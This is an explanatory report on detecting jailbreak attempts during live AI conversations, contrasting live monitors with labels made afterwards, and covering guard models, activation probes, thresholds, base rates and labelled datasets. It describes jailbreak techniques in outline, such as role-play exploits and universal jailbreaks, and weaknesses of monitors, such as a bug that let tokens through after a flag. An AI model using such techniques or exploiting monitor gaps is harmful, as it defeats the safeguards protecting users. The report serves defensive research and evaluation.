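# Detecting jailbreak attempts in live AI conversations: why labels made afterwards are not enough

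## What is a jailbreak attempt, and what does it take to detect one live?

A jailbreak attempt is a message, or a series of messages, meant to get an AI model to give help that its safety rules forbid. It counts as an attempt whether or not it works. The developer sets the rules and enforces them in layers. The rules usually forbid help with tasks such as writing malware or breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards around the company's Astra model, lists refusals by the model, classifiers that act on live traffic, and offline detection among these layers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for a competing model, Claude Fable 5.

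A live monitor judges an exchange (a user's input and the model's reply) while it is happening, and can stop it. In offline annotation, people or a model label stored conversations after they have ended. Researchers train most detectors on offline labels, and mostly test them against such labels too. But a live monitor has to judge an exchange before the reply is finished, while the annotator could read the whole reply.

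### How a model writes a reply, and why refusals fail

A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It processes the whole input, computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply ends. *TrajGuard* (2026) proposes a monitor that works during this process. In its notation, the model starts from a prompt *x* and generates one token at each time step *t*, along with a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the model. At step *t*, a monitor can use only the tokens and hidden states up to *t*, because the later ones do not exist yet.

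Safety training makes a model likely to refuse forbidden requests, but it doesn't give the model a rule to look up before answering. In *Explained*, a newspaper primer on jailbreaks, Kumari describes a conflict between training a model to follow instructions and be useful, and then training it to refuse some instructions. The refusal training cannot include every way of framing a request, so a request that the model would refuse in plain words may get through as part of a role-play, in translation or in coded language. Chance also matters, since a prompt that fails once may produce a different result when the user repeats it.

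In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an Anthropic model on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The model alone refused 14% of them, while the system with classifiers checking the model's inputs and outputs refused over 95%. Models have improved since. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used different tests, so the figures do not form a single trend, but even Astra leaves about one request in twelve for other layers to catch. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

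### Exploit and payload

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides a malicious prompt into two parts. The payload is the harmful question or instruction, and the exploit is the text the attacker has written around it to get past the model's safety training. For example, an instruction to play a character who has no rules would be an exploit, and whatever the user then asks the character to do would be the payload.

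A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works with many different harmful requests, so one person can write it and others can insert their own requests. Sharma and colleagues reserve the term "universal" for a strategy that reliably defeats the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed answers. They concentrate on this case because a dangerous technical project takes many steps, and a novice who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Universal jailbreaks still turn up. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports one that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

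Real prompts do not always divide neatly into an exploit and a payload. Piet and colleagues examined 2,674 prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks and found 866 exploits with no payload and only 72 prompts that contained both parts. The remaining 1,736 included harmless prompts and long role-play stories that were each written for a single purpose, so nobody could insert a different request into them.

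### Four things a detector might be asked to find

Suppose a school's homework assistant has a rule against mocking real people. A teacher preparing a lesson on bullying asks it which kinds of insult hurt children most. The topic is harmful, but the teacher isn't trying to get the assistant to break its rule. Then a pupil tells the assistant to play a rude character and write a mocking rhyme about a classmate. The assistant declines, so this is a failed jailbreak attempt. The pupil rewords the role and gets the rhyme, which makes the second attempt a successful jailbreak with a harmful reply. Another pupil asks for a similar rhyme without any role-play or other trick, and the assistant writes it, so the reply is harmful even though there was no jailbreak.

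A detector built for one of these targets will do badly on the others. Blocking by topic is the crudest choice, and it hurts people like the teacher. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting that many harmless questions would go to a less capable model. Two months later, a finer-grained classifier cut those diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Even a careful reading of a request may not settle whether it is harmful, because the answer can depend on facts that aren't in the message. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers sorts requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It notes that in the high-risk dual use group, a legitimate security test differs from an attack in who is doing the work and with what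 authority.

Some designs try to separate the attempt from the topic. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) describes one called JBShield, which measures two signals inside the model, one for toxic content and one for jailbreak manipulation. It relies on the two occurring together. In the school example, the teacher's question should produce only the first signal. A pupil who used the rude-character trick to ask for a poem about spring might produce only the second.

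Detectors that examine replies have the opposite problem. They flag the second pupil's rhyme as well as the first's. Piet and colleagues count this as an error when the aim is to find jailbreaks, but it isn't one for a company that only wants to keep mocking rhymes off the screen.

A jailbreak's success is hard to define because it comes in degrees. In their tests with human attackers, Sharma and colleagues checked whether an answer contained at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Developer and attacker may even disagree about whether a jailbreak has taken place, as happened shortly after Fable 5's launch, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Nobody can judge success before the model replies, but a monitor can often recognise an attempt from the input alone. Piet and colleagues therefore require a blocking detector to stop every successful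 jailbreak but let it classify failed attempts either way.

### One exchange from input to review

The pupil's second, successful try passes through these stages:

| Stage | What exists by then | What a live monitor can do | What offline annotation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input arrives | The new message and any earlier ones | Block it before the model starts | Nothing yet |
| Model processes the input | Also the model's internal values for the input | Score those values | Nothing yet |
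| First token | The opening of the reply | Stop it before the pupil reads anything | Nothing yet |
| Streamed reply | A growing part of the rhyme | Cut off the rest | Nothing yet |
| Reply ends | The whole rhyme, already on the screen | Block the next message | Nothing yet |
| Storage | A record of the exchange | Nothing more for this exchange | Select it for labelling |
| Later review | The whole conversation, including what the pupil did next | Nothing more for this exchange | Label it, compare it with others, revise the label |

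Streaming means showing the reply piece by piece as the model writes it, which is why the middle rows matter. Some detectors work only at the point shown in the second row. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) places its check at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that covers more of the exchange. It assesses the prompt alone, then assesses the reply in batches of tokens, always together with the input. They found that certain disguised requests often become detectable only after the model has begun to answer.

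A live monitor also depends on the code that stops a response once the classifier flags it. When people attacked Sharma and colleagues' system, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. Scoring the classifier on stored conversations would not have exposed this error.

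Someone reviewing a conversation afterwards has time to experiment. Piet and colleagues built a procedure that removes the harmful request from a suspicious exchange, inserts ten others into the same surrounding text, and counts how many kinds of harmful reply result. A high count is good evidence of a universal jailbreak, but they say the procedure takes far too much computation to run on every input.

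### Guard models, probes and the two kinds of error

A guard model is a separate language model trained to classify inputs or replies as safe or unsafe. If a company using the older type changes its policy, it has to collect new examples of violations and retrain the classifier (Fortune, 2025). Newer guard models from OpenAI take the written policy as part of their input. These models adapt faster but need more computing power and time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

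An activation probe is a small classifier that works on the internal values the monitored model already computes. The simplest version in Cunningham and colleagues' work multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1, which takes almost no extra computation. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) also found that detectors tied to one fixed layer of the model are brittle when attackers design their prompts with the detector in mind.

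Either kind of detector typically produces a score and raises a flag when the score is above a threshold that the operator chooses. Suppose a detector scores 100 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 harmless exchanges, and the operator tries two thresholds. These counts are invented, and real traffic contains a far smaller share of attempts.

| | High threshold: flagged | High threshold: not flagged | Low threshold: flagged | Low threshold: not flagged |
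|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 jailbreak attempts | 90 | 10 | 97 | 3 |
| 1,000 harmless exchanges | 10 | 990 | 40 | 960 |

The miss rate, the share of attempts that the detector fails to flag, is 10% at the high threshold and 3% at the low one. Lowering the threshold also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that the detector flags, from 1% to 4%. The flag rate, the share of all traffic that it flags, rises from about 9% to about 12%. The same detector produces both miss rates, so a miss rate means little without its false positive rate. Piet and colleagues therefore compare detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, Meta's PromptGuard detector missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks in their collection, and their own baseline classifier missed 2.0%.

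Developers often set the threshold according to how much harmless traffic the system would refuse. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers stricter, so that they also blocked a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. The company expected the false positives to frustrate users, but a jailbreak that has only a slight effect on the classifier falls within this margin and gains the attacker little.

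### Delay, labels and updates

A live monitor faces three constraints that an offline annotator does not. The first is delay. Sharma and colleagues require that a safeguard not interrupt streaming or lengthen the wait for the first token, and *TrajGuard* adds that monitoring should take little computation at most steps of the reply. The verdict must also arrive before the rhyme is on the screen, because after that even an accurate verdict is too late to protect the classmate.

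The labels are also a constraint, because they rarely match the decision the monitor has to make. In Cunningham and colleagues' training data, each whole exchange has a single label, harmful or not. Their monitor has to judge the reply throughout, including at points where the text so far is still innocent. A label on the pupil's exchange records that it ended badly, but not at which word a monitor should have stepped in.

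Defences also need updating, because attackers change their methods. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues observe that the safety training of models in service is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate detector is easier to replace. When Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, a US export-control order over the report led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. Anthropic had a new classifier ready 18 days later, by 30 June 2026. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The biology classifier took several weeks to revise, during which Fable 5 was in public use.

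## What do labels made after the fact record?

Several decisions shape an offline label before anyone judges whether a message was a jailbreak attempt. The people building the dataset choose which conversations to collect, which to discard unread, and how much of each one the annotators will see. They also write the guidelines and decide what happens when annotators disagree. Two datasets show how much these choices can differ. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains labelled messages that real users sent to Vicuna, a public chatbot. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) is a larger collection, built at the chip company Nvidia to train guard models that businesses could use.

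### Collecting and filtering

Lin and colleagues took a random sample of Vicuna conversations from two weeks in spring 2023. They removed noise, personal details and the few messages that weren't in English, and kept only the first round of each conversation. Since few of the messages would be toxic, they ran them through Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. They counted anything that scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic, without anyone reading it. In the first batch of 7,599 messages, this set aside 4,668 and left 2,931 for people to label.

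In a trial, the filter discarded only 1 of 48 toxic messages, which suggests it keeps most toxic messages. But if the trial resembled the finished dataset, only about a dozen of the 48 were jailbreak attempts, so the trial gives little evidence of how many attempts the filter discarded.

Ghosh and colleagues took prompts from four existing collections, one of which consists of jailbreaks, rather than from live traffic. They used the open model Mistral-7B to write the replies. It complied with many harmful requests, so they added 5,200 refusals written by another model. Of the 29,048 examples that people labelled, just over half (15,012) were labelled unsafe, compared with 7.1% labelled toxic in ToxicChat.

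### What the guidelines ask

Lin and colleagues began with a yes-or-no label for toxicity, based on an existing definition of undesired content. During the first round of annotation, they noticed messages that wrapped a toxic request in harmless-looking text and added a separate jailbreak label. It applies to 1.75% of the 10,166 messages in the finished dataset.

The Aegis2.0 guidelines list categories of harm such as violence, harassment and malware, but not jailbreaking. Annotators were supposed to judge the context and tone of a text instead of reacting to single words. If they were unsure, they could choose "needs caution", which became the majority label for 3,840 examples. For their experiments, Ghosh and colleagues changed all of these to "safe" because they wanted a permissive guard model. About 13% of the human-labelled examples are therefore labelled "safe" because of a product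 decision, and a stricter company could label the same examples "unsafe".

For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students label prompts by the user's purpose. The students read a prompt with no reply or earlier label, wrote one sentence describing what the user wanted, and then rated its harm on a four-point scale. The guidelines required them to describe the goal and leave out the method of attack. Under these rules, the pupil who uses the rude-character trick to get a poem about spring has written a safe prompt. A detector trained on the ratings would learn to recognise harmful goals, which is useful, but not jailbreak attempts as such.

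### How often the judges agree

Four of the researchers labelled ToxicChat themselves. On a shared trial set of 720 messages, they agreed 96.11% of the time. Much of that agreement could have come from chance, because only 7.22% of the messages were toxic. Two people who each labelled a random 7.22% of the messages toxic would agree on about 87% of the set.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, then

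κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether a model had complied with a malicious request in 1,050 exchanges. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. They agreed on 92.57% of the exchanges, but chance alone would produce 77.9% agreement. This gives a κ of 0.66, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.

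Models now do much of this judging. In the same test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with one of the two people on 95.43% of the exchanges, more often than the two people agreed with each other. Mishra and colleagues then used it to label all 41,944 exchanges in their dataset. The test is a weaker guarantee of those labels' accuracy, because Gemini marked 15.5% of the test exchanges as harmful but only 3.66% of the full dataset. When harm is rarer, harmless exchanges marked by mistake make up a larger share of the harmful labels. If Gemini wrongly marked just 1% of the harmless exchanges, roughly 400 of its 1,535 harmful labels would be wrong.

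Agreement also depends on how hard the question is. Experts who check the results of jailbreak tests mostly decide whether the model did what the attacker wanted, and they usually agree. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts gave the same verdict on 93.43% of 700 results, and in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three gave identical labels to 91 of 100 conversations. Ghosh and colleagues report agreement of about 74% between annotators who had to choose from many categories of harm.

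Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only prompts to which a group of trained classifiers gave a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. On these, κ was 0.55 after they reduced the four-point scale to safe or harmful. The prompts came from an existing training set, WildGuardMix, and the new human labels contradicted the old ones for 27.5% of them. Of all the prompts, 15.2% moved from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. A typical label took 57 seconds. So when people have only the prompt, as a monitor does when it checks an input, they often disagree about borderline cases even with about a minute to think.

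### Settling disagreements

Every dataset needs a rule for turning conflicting opinions into one label. For ToxicChat, two annotators saw each message, and the group discussed every conflict until they agreed. They then used GPT-4 to search the messages labeled non-toxic for toxic ones they had missed. Ghosh and colleagues collected at least three labels per example from a team of twelve and took the majority. Supervisors also audited 10–15% of each batch and sent corrections back to the annotators.

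Some newer procedures give models a larger part in labeling. *AICompanionBench* (2026), a dataset of conversations with AI companions, used one trained annotator and six models. Human and model labels agreed only moderately (κ = 0.59), so the annotator reviewed the labels while looking at the models' answers, then finalized them. The review may well have corrected some mistakes, but the final labels are no longer an independent check on those models.

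*ForeSight* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which three judge models label each reply and only replies with unanimous verdicts enter the main experiments. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 731 prompts from ToxicChat, the judges disagreed on 236 of the replies. The rule therefore excludes almost a third of the replies, which would be the hardest for a detector to classify, but a live monitor has to classify those too.

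### What a collection of "jailbreaks" contained

A label can also mislead because someone reuses it for a purpose its makers never had in mind. JailbreakHub is a public collection of prompts from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Piet and colleagues wanted dated examples of universal jailbreaks for training and testing detectors, and its labels seemed to offer them. They took 3,219 prompts marked as jailbreaks, removed duplicates, and sorted the remaining 2,674 in three steps:

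| Step | Prompts handled | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Remove long role-play stories by keyword | 1,036 | None |
| Pick out likely jailbreaks by their typical phrases, then check each by hand | 318 | 223, all without a payload |
| Sort everything else by hand into six categories | 1,320 | 643 without a payload, 72 with one |
| Total | 2,674 | 938 |

The paper lists 866 universal jailbreaks without a payload and 72 with one, a total of 938, but elsewhere gives the total as 900. By either count, about a third of the prompts marked as jailbreaks were the kind needed for a detector of universal jailbreaks.

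Some of the other 1,736 labels were correct, because single-purpose role-plays, mostly written to get explicit content out of a model, are still jailbreak attempts. The rest included harmless prompts, harmful questions asked without any trick, and instructions to the reader on how to use a prompt. JailbreakHub's makers had not designed it for training detectors, and they gave all of these the same label.

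The 866 prompts without a payload contain no harmful request, so Piet and colleagues attached to each a different harmful question from other collections. The resulting examples are plausible attacks, but nobody is known to have sent them in that form.

The harmless side of their benchmark had the opposite problem, because it came from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations, and some of those users had surely tried jailbreaks. To find them, Piet and colleagues had a Mistral model answer every prompt and ran OpenAI's moderation tool over the answers. They then read the 1,200 prompts that had produced toxic output and found 54 jailbreaks. They put the remaining 19,650 prompts in the benchmark as benign. For most of these, "benign" means only that the moderation tool didn't flag Mistral's answer, so a jailbreak that Mistral refused would still be among them.

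### Searching stored logs

Jailbreaks that people publish on forums are fairly easy to study, but when someone keeps a working jailbreak private, the only trace is in the conversation logs. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool to help analysts find these unpublished jailbreaks among hundreds of thousands of stored conversations.

The analyst first filters the conversations, for example keeping only those in which a moderation tool flagged something. The software places the remaining conversations on a map, with similar ones close together, and adds 666 jailbreaks that other researchers had already reported. Each region of the map shows an attack success rate, the share of its conversations in which the moderation tool flagged at least one of the model's replies. The analyst can open a conversation from a suspicious region. A bar beside each user message shows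 how closely the message resembles the nearest reported jailbreak, and the analyst can compare the two texts side by side.

One safety researcher who tried the tool filtered a collection of a million conversations down to 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4. A region with a high success rate contained several conversations that began similarly. In one of them, the moderation tool had flagged the user's second message, and it had also flagged the model's replies from the sixth round onwards. The tool is meant to find prompts like this one, which differed from the reported jailbreaks.

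Jin and colleagues tested the tool through case studies and interviews with nine experts. The results show that analysts can find jailbreaks with it, but not how many they miss. An analyst who filters for flagged replies will also never see a jailbreak if the moderation tool did not flag its harmful output.

### Three kinds of hindsight

Annotators often see the model's reply when they label a prompt. For Aegis2.0, they gave the prompt and reply a single label, which then became the prompt's label. Ghosh and colleagues did this because a jailbreak prompt can look safe, and a harmful reply is good evidence that the prompt was not safe. But the reply came from Mistral-7B, and another model might have refused.

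Models can differ widely in which prompts they answer harmfully. Mishra and colleagues gave seven open models the same 6,000 prompts. At least one model gave a harmful reply to 509 of them, but all seven did so for only 18, and exactly one did so for 159. In *ForeSight*, the judges unanimously called 256 of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to 550 prompts harmful, but only 9 of the replies from Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. A monitor trained on prompt labels derived from another model's replies is partly learning to predict how that model would have answered.

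Some labels depend on the model's reply, but a live monitor has none of it when the input arrives and only part of it while the model is writing. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic scorer finds both the user's and the model's text toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's text is toxic. A monitor can't assign either label before the model answers. The rule also misses politely worded attempts that the model refuses.

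Annotators who read whole conversations know what happened after each message. Under Jin and colleagues' rule, one flagged reply makes the whole conversation an "attack success". In the case their expert found, that label covers the first five rounds, although the moderation tool flagged none of the replies in them. A live monitor at round two would have had only the user's two messages and one harmless reply. The *Mass-Scale Analysis* data include conversations from public hacking events, and a manual check found that most of these conversations were not jailbreak attempts. Users were asking general knowledge questions or testing what the system could do, probably to prepare for a later attempt. An annotator who can see that later attempt may recognise the earlier questions as preparation, but they are ordinary questions when they arrive.

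Finally, an annotator may know about an attack that nobody had described when the message was sent. Piet and colleagues could search JailbreakHub for typical phrases because many users had already copied and shared the jailbreaks containing them. Lin and colleagues did not have a jailbreak label until they had started reading the messages it would apply to. A live monitor can use only what its builders knew when they last updated it and what it can generalise from that.

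In their formal description of the problem, Piet and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts changes over time while each prompt's correct label stays the same. This is reasonable as a definition, since whether a message is a jailbreak attempt doesn't depend on when someone notices it. But people's ability to assign the correct label does change. If annotators label February's messages in December, their labels are right for counting how many attacks got through in February. The same labels can make the builders of a February detector seem careless for missing attacks they had no way of knowing about. This problem is separate from the gradual loss of accuracy that Piet and colleagues measured in a detector they never updated.

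### How the labelled unit limits the detector

In the school example, the labels depend heavily on what the annotator attaches them to. One pupil tries the rude-character trick twice, and it works only the second time. Another pupil asks directly for a mocking rhyme and gets it.

| Unit labelled | First try, declined | Second try, rhyme written | Plain request, rhyme written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (is it a jailbreak attempt?) | Yes | Yes | No |
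| Exchange (is the reply harmful?) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation (did it contain harm?) | Yes, one label for both tries | Yes, one label for both tries | Yes |

A detector trained on the prompt labels learns to recognise the trick, but not to tell whether it worked. One trained on the exchange labels learns what a harmful reply looks like. The declined exchange and the successful one share the same conversation label, so a detector trained on that label may learn to treat a refusal as a sign of harm.

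Ghosh and colleagues ran into this problem because their annotators had labelled whole dialogues. An unsafe label could mean that the model had complied with an unsafe request or that it had properly refused one. They therefore had three language models vote on the replies in the unsafe dialogues. For comparison, they also trained a guard model without the votes, giving each reply its dialogue's label. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful items a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Without the votes, F1 on two test sets of replies fell from 0.753 to 0.511 and from 0.789 to 0.521. They describe the lower scores as no better than chance. The guard model trained without the votes still classified prompts about as well as the one trained with them.

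The unit being labelled also helps to explain two results that seem to conflict. Lin and colleagues expected their classifier to do better when it was shown the chatbot's reply, but F1 rose only from 0.721 to 0.726, and the share of jailbreaks it caught fell slightly. The reply helped much more in Mishra and colleagues' tests, where four of the five classifiers scored about 0.53 or 0.54 with the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.70 with the reply added. ToxicChat's labels, which Lin and colleagues used, describe the user's message, so most of what the classifier needs is in that message, whereas Mishra and colleagues' labels describe how the model responded to it. Mishra and colleagues' comparison somewhat favours the reply, because they trained every classifier on prompts and replies together and then withheld the reply for the prompt-only test.

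In a direct comparison, prompt labels and reply labels agreed on only 50.46% of the exchanges, with a κ of 0.06. Much of the disagreement comes from malicious requests that models safely declined. Some comes from inconsistent prompt labels, because "malicious" means a harmful instruction in one source but prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's existing instructions, in two others. Merging such sources produces a single column of labels with more than one meaning.

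Some labels cover only part of a conversation. ToxicChat includes only the first round of each one, so a detector trained on it can't learn how an attempt builds up. *Jailbreak Distillation* judges only the last reply, and warns that this may undercount attacks that spread harmful content over several replies.

### Why live systems still need these labels

Despite these problems, labelled conversations are much better training data for a live monitor than older toxicity datasets. Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested it on ToxicChat. After training on six older toxicity datasets together, it caught 5.1% of the jailbreaks. After training on ToxicChat's own labels, it caught 83.5%. After training on just one of the older datasets, it caught 80%, but only about a fifth of its toxicity flags were correct.

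Better labels also produce better detectors, even if annotators disagree about individual cases. Ferrao and colleagues trained a classifier on the same prompts with the original WildGuardMix labels and then with their own. The new labels raised its average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding written descriptions of what the user wanted raised it to 0.822. The gains are modest, but the prompts, the model and the training method stayed the same.

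Operators also need labelled data to measure how well an existing detector works. Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool, as it stood in 2023, caught 10.5% of ToxicChat's jailbreaks, and that Perspective caught 1.2%. Neither tool's own output could have shown this, since a missed jailbreak produces no flag. Similarly, the operator of a monitor in service today can count the false positives by reviewing every flag, but to find the misses, someone has to search the unflagged traffic afterwards, as Piet and colleagues did with WildChat.

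## Why do detectors that test well fail on live traffic?

Researchers usually test detectors on collections in which a large share of the prompts are attacks. Fomin's benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 18 datasets, and 47% of its prompts are malicious. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a detector whose makers reported 96.01% accuracy on a sample that was half attacks. Attacks make up a much smaller share of live traffic, and this alone can make nearly all of a good detector's flags wrong. The attacks and harmless messages may also look different from those in the test, which changes the error rates themselves.

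### When attempts are rare, most flags are wrong

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1 in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt. These numbers are illustrative. They give 1,000 attempts and 9,999,000 harmless exchanges. A detector that catches 99% of the attempts flags 990 of them, and its false positive rate decides how many harmless exchanges it flags as well:

| False positive rate | Attempts flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
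|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 99,990 | About 1% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,999 | About 9% |
| 0.05% | 990 | About 5,000 | About 17% |

On a test set of 1,000 attempts and 1,000 harmless exchanges, the detector with the 1% rate would flag 990 attempts and 10 harmless exchanges, so 99% of its flags would be right. Its error rates are the same on the test set and on live traffic.

The share of flags that are right is called precision. If *π* is the share of traffic that consists of attempts, *r* the share of attempts the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate, then

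precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When attempts are rare, precision stays low unless the false positive rate *f* is about as small as the base rate *π*. In the example, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the flags to be right. Catching every attempt instead of 99% of them would add only ten correct flags a day.

A monitor that blocks whatever the 1% detector flags would block about 100,000 harmless exchanges a day. Having people check the flags first would not help much, because reviewing one day's flags would take about 1,600 hours at 57 seconds each, the typical time Ferrao and colleagues' annotators took per label.

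Computer security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it for network intrusion detection. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows, for deepfake defences, how the required rate falls as attacks become rarer. If 1% of interactions are attacks, a defence that stops 90% of them and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6%. If attacks are ten times rarer, the false positive rate must fall to 0.1% to give almost the same precision, 47.4%.

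The paper recommends calculating precision for a range of attack rates, because operators seldom know the true one. The range is wide for jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues found 54 in WildChat, or 1 in 365 prompts (about 0.27%), while the share in ToxicChat was 1.75%. At the WildChat rate, about 21% of the 1% detector's flags would be correct.

### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so harmless exchanges largely determine how many flags a threshold produces. Operators therefore start by deciding what share of harmless traffic they are willing to flag. They score a sample of harmless exchanges and set the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds, which is the 99th percentile if the share is 1%. This step requires no attacks, which is useful because confirmed examples are scarce and attackers keep changing their methods. Operators then run the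 detector on known attacks and count how many it catches at that threshold.

The sample has to be large. In a sample of 200 messages, each message is 0.5% of the total, so the operator cannot set a threshold that only 0.1% of messages exceed. Even in a sample of 10,000, only ten messages would exceed it.

The harmless prompts used to set a threshold also have to resemble real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal values and one that measures how unusual the text is, each on four open models. It set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the thresholds to prompts from real users. The detector from *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20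 detector-model combinations exceeded 5%.

With only 200 prompts, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but most were higher. Samples of the same size from ToxicChat gave better thresholds, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. The curated prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the thresholds too low.

Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rates close to 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. Across twelve kinds of jailbreak, a linear probe on Llama 2 caught an average of 95.4% of attacks with the Dolly threshold but 70.5% with the ToxicChat threshold. When the allowed false positive rate was lowered to 1%, no detector that uses internal values caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model.

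This weakness is often hard to see in papers because they report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how rare attacks are. For one kind of attack on Llama 2, the *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* detector had an AUROC of 0.942. It caught only 11.4% of these attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, but all of them at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. Most of these attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top 5.4%, so the stricter threshold missed them.

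Tehabsim and colleagues also tried to close this gap by adding similar attacks to the examples the detector compares each prompt with. On Llama 3, detection of this kind of attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted attack too, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who patches a detector against one attack therefore has to retest it on all the others. All these attacks were already published, and the attacker made no effort to avoid the detector.

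### Repeated checks add up

A false positive rate usually refers to a single check, but a live monitor may check a conversation many times. If it makes 20 independent checks, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance that a harmless conversation passes all of them is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, so the monitor wrongly flags about 2% of harmless conversations. At 1% per check, it would flag about 18%. To flag only 0.1% of harmless conversations, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.005% per check.

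Checks within one conversation are rarely independent. A student's questions about how malware works may look suspicious at every turn, while a conversation about gardening never does. The share of harmless conversations flagged is then between 0.1% and 2%, and the false alarms repeatedly affect the same people. A developer who reports a false positive rate should therefore say whether it applies to a message, a conversation or some shorter piece of text.

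### How Google DeepMind tested probes for Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, described activation probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes look for the harmful request itself, with or without a jailbreak around it. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data different from the training data:

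| Kind of input | Used for training | Used to set the threshold | Used in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long harmless inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
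| Very long inputs containing an attack | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks rewritten by another model | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one column. The ordinary requests used for training came from one Google product, and those used for the threshold and the test came from another. All the ordinary requests in the test were about coding, but none of those used to set the threshold were. The training data included 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn ones.

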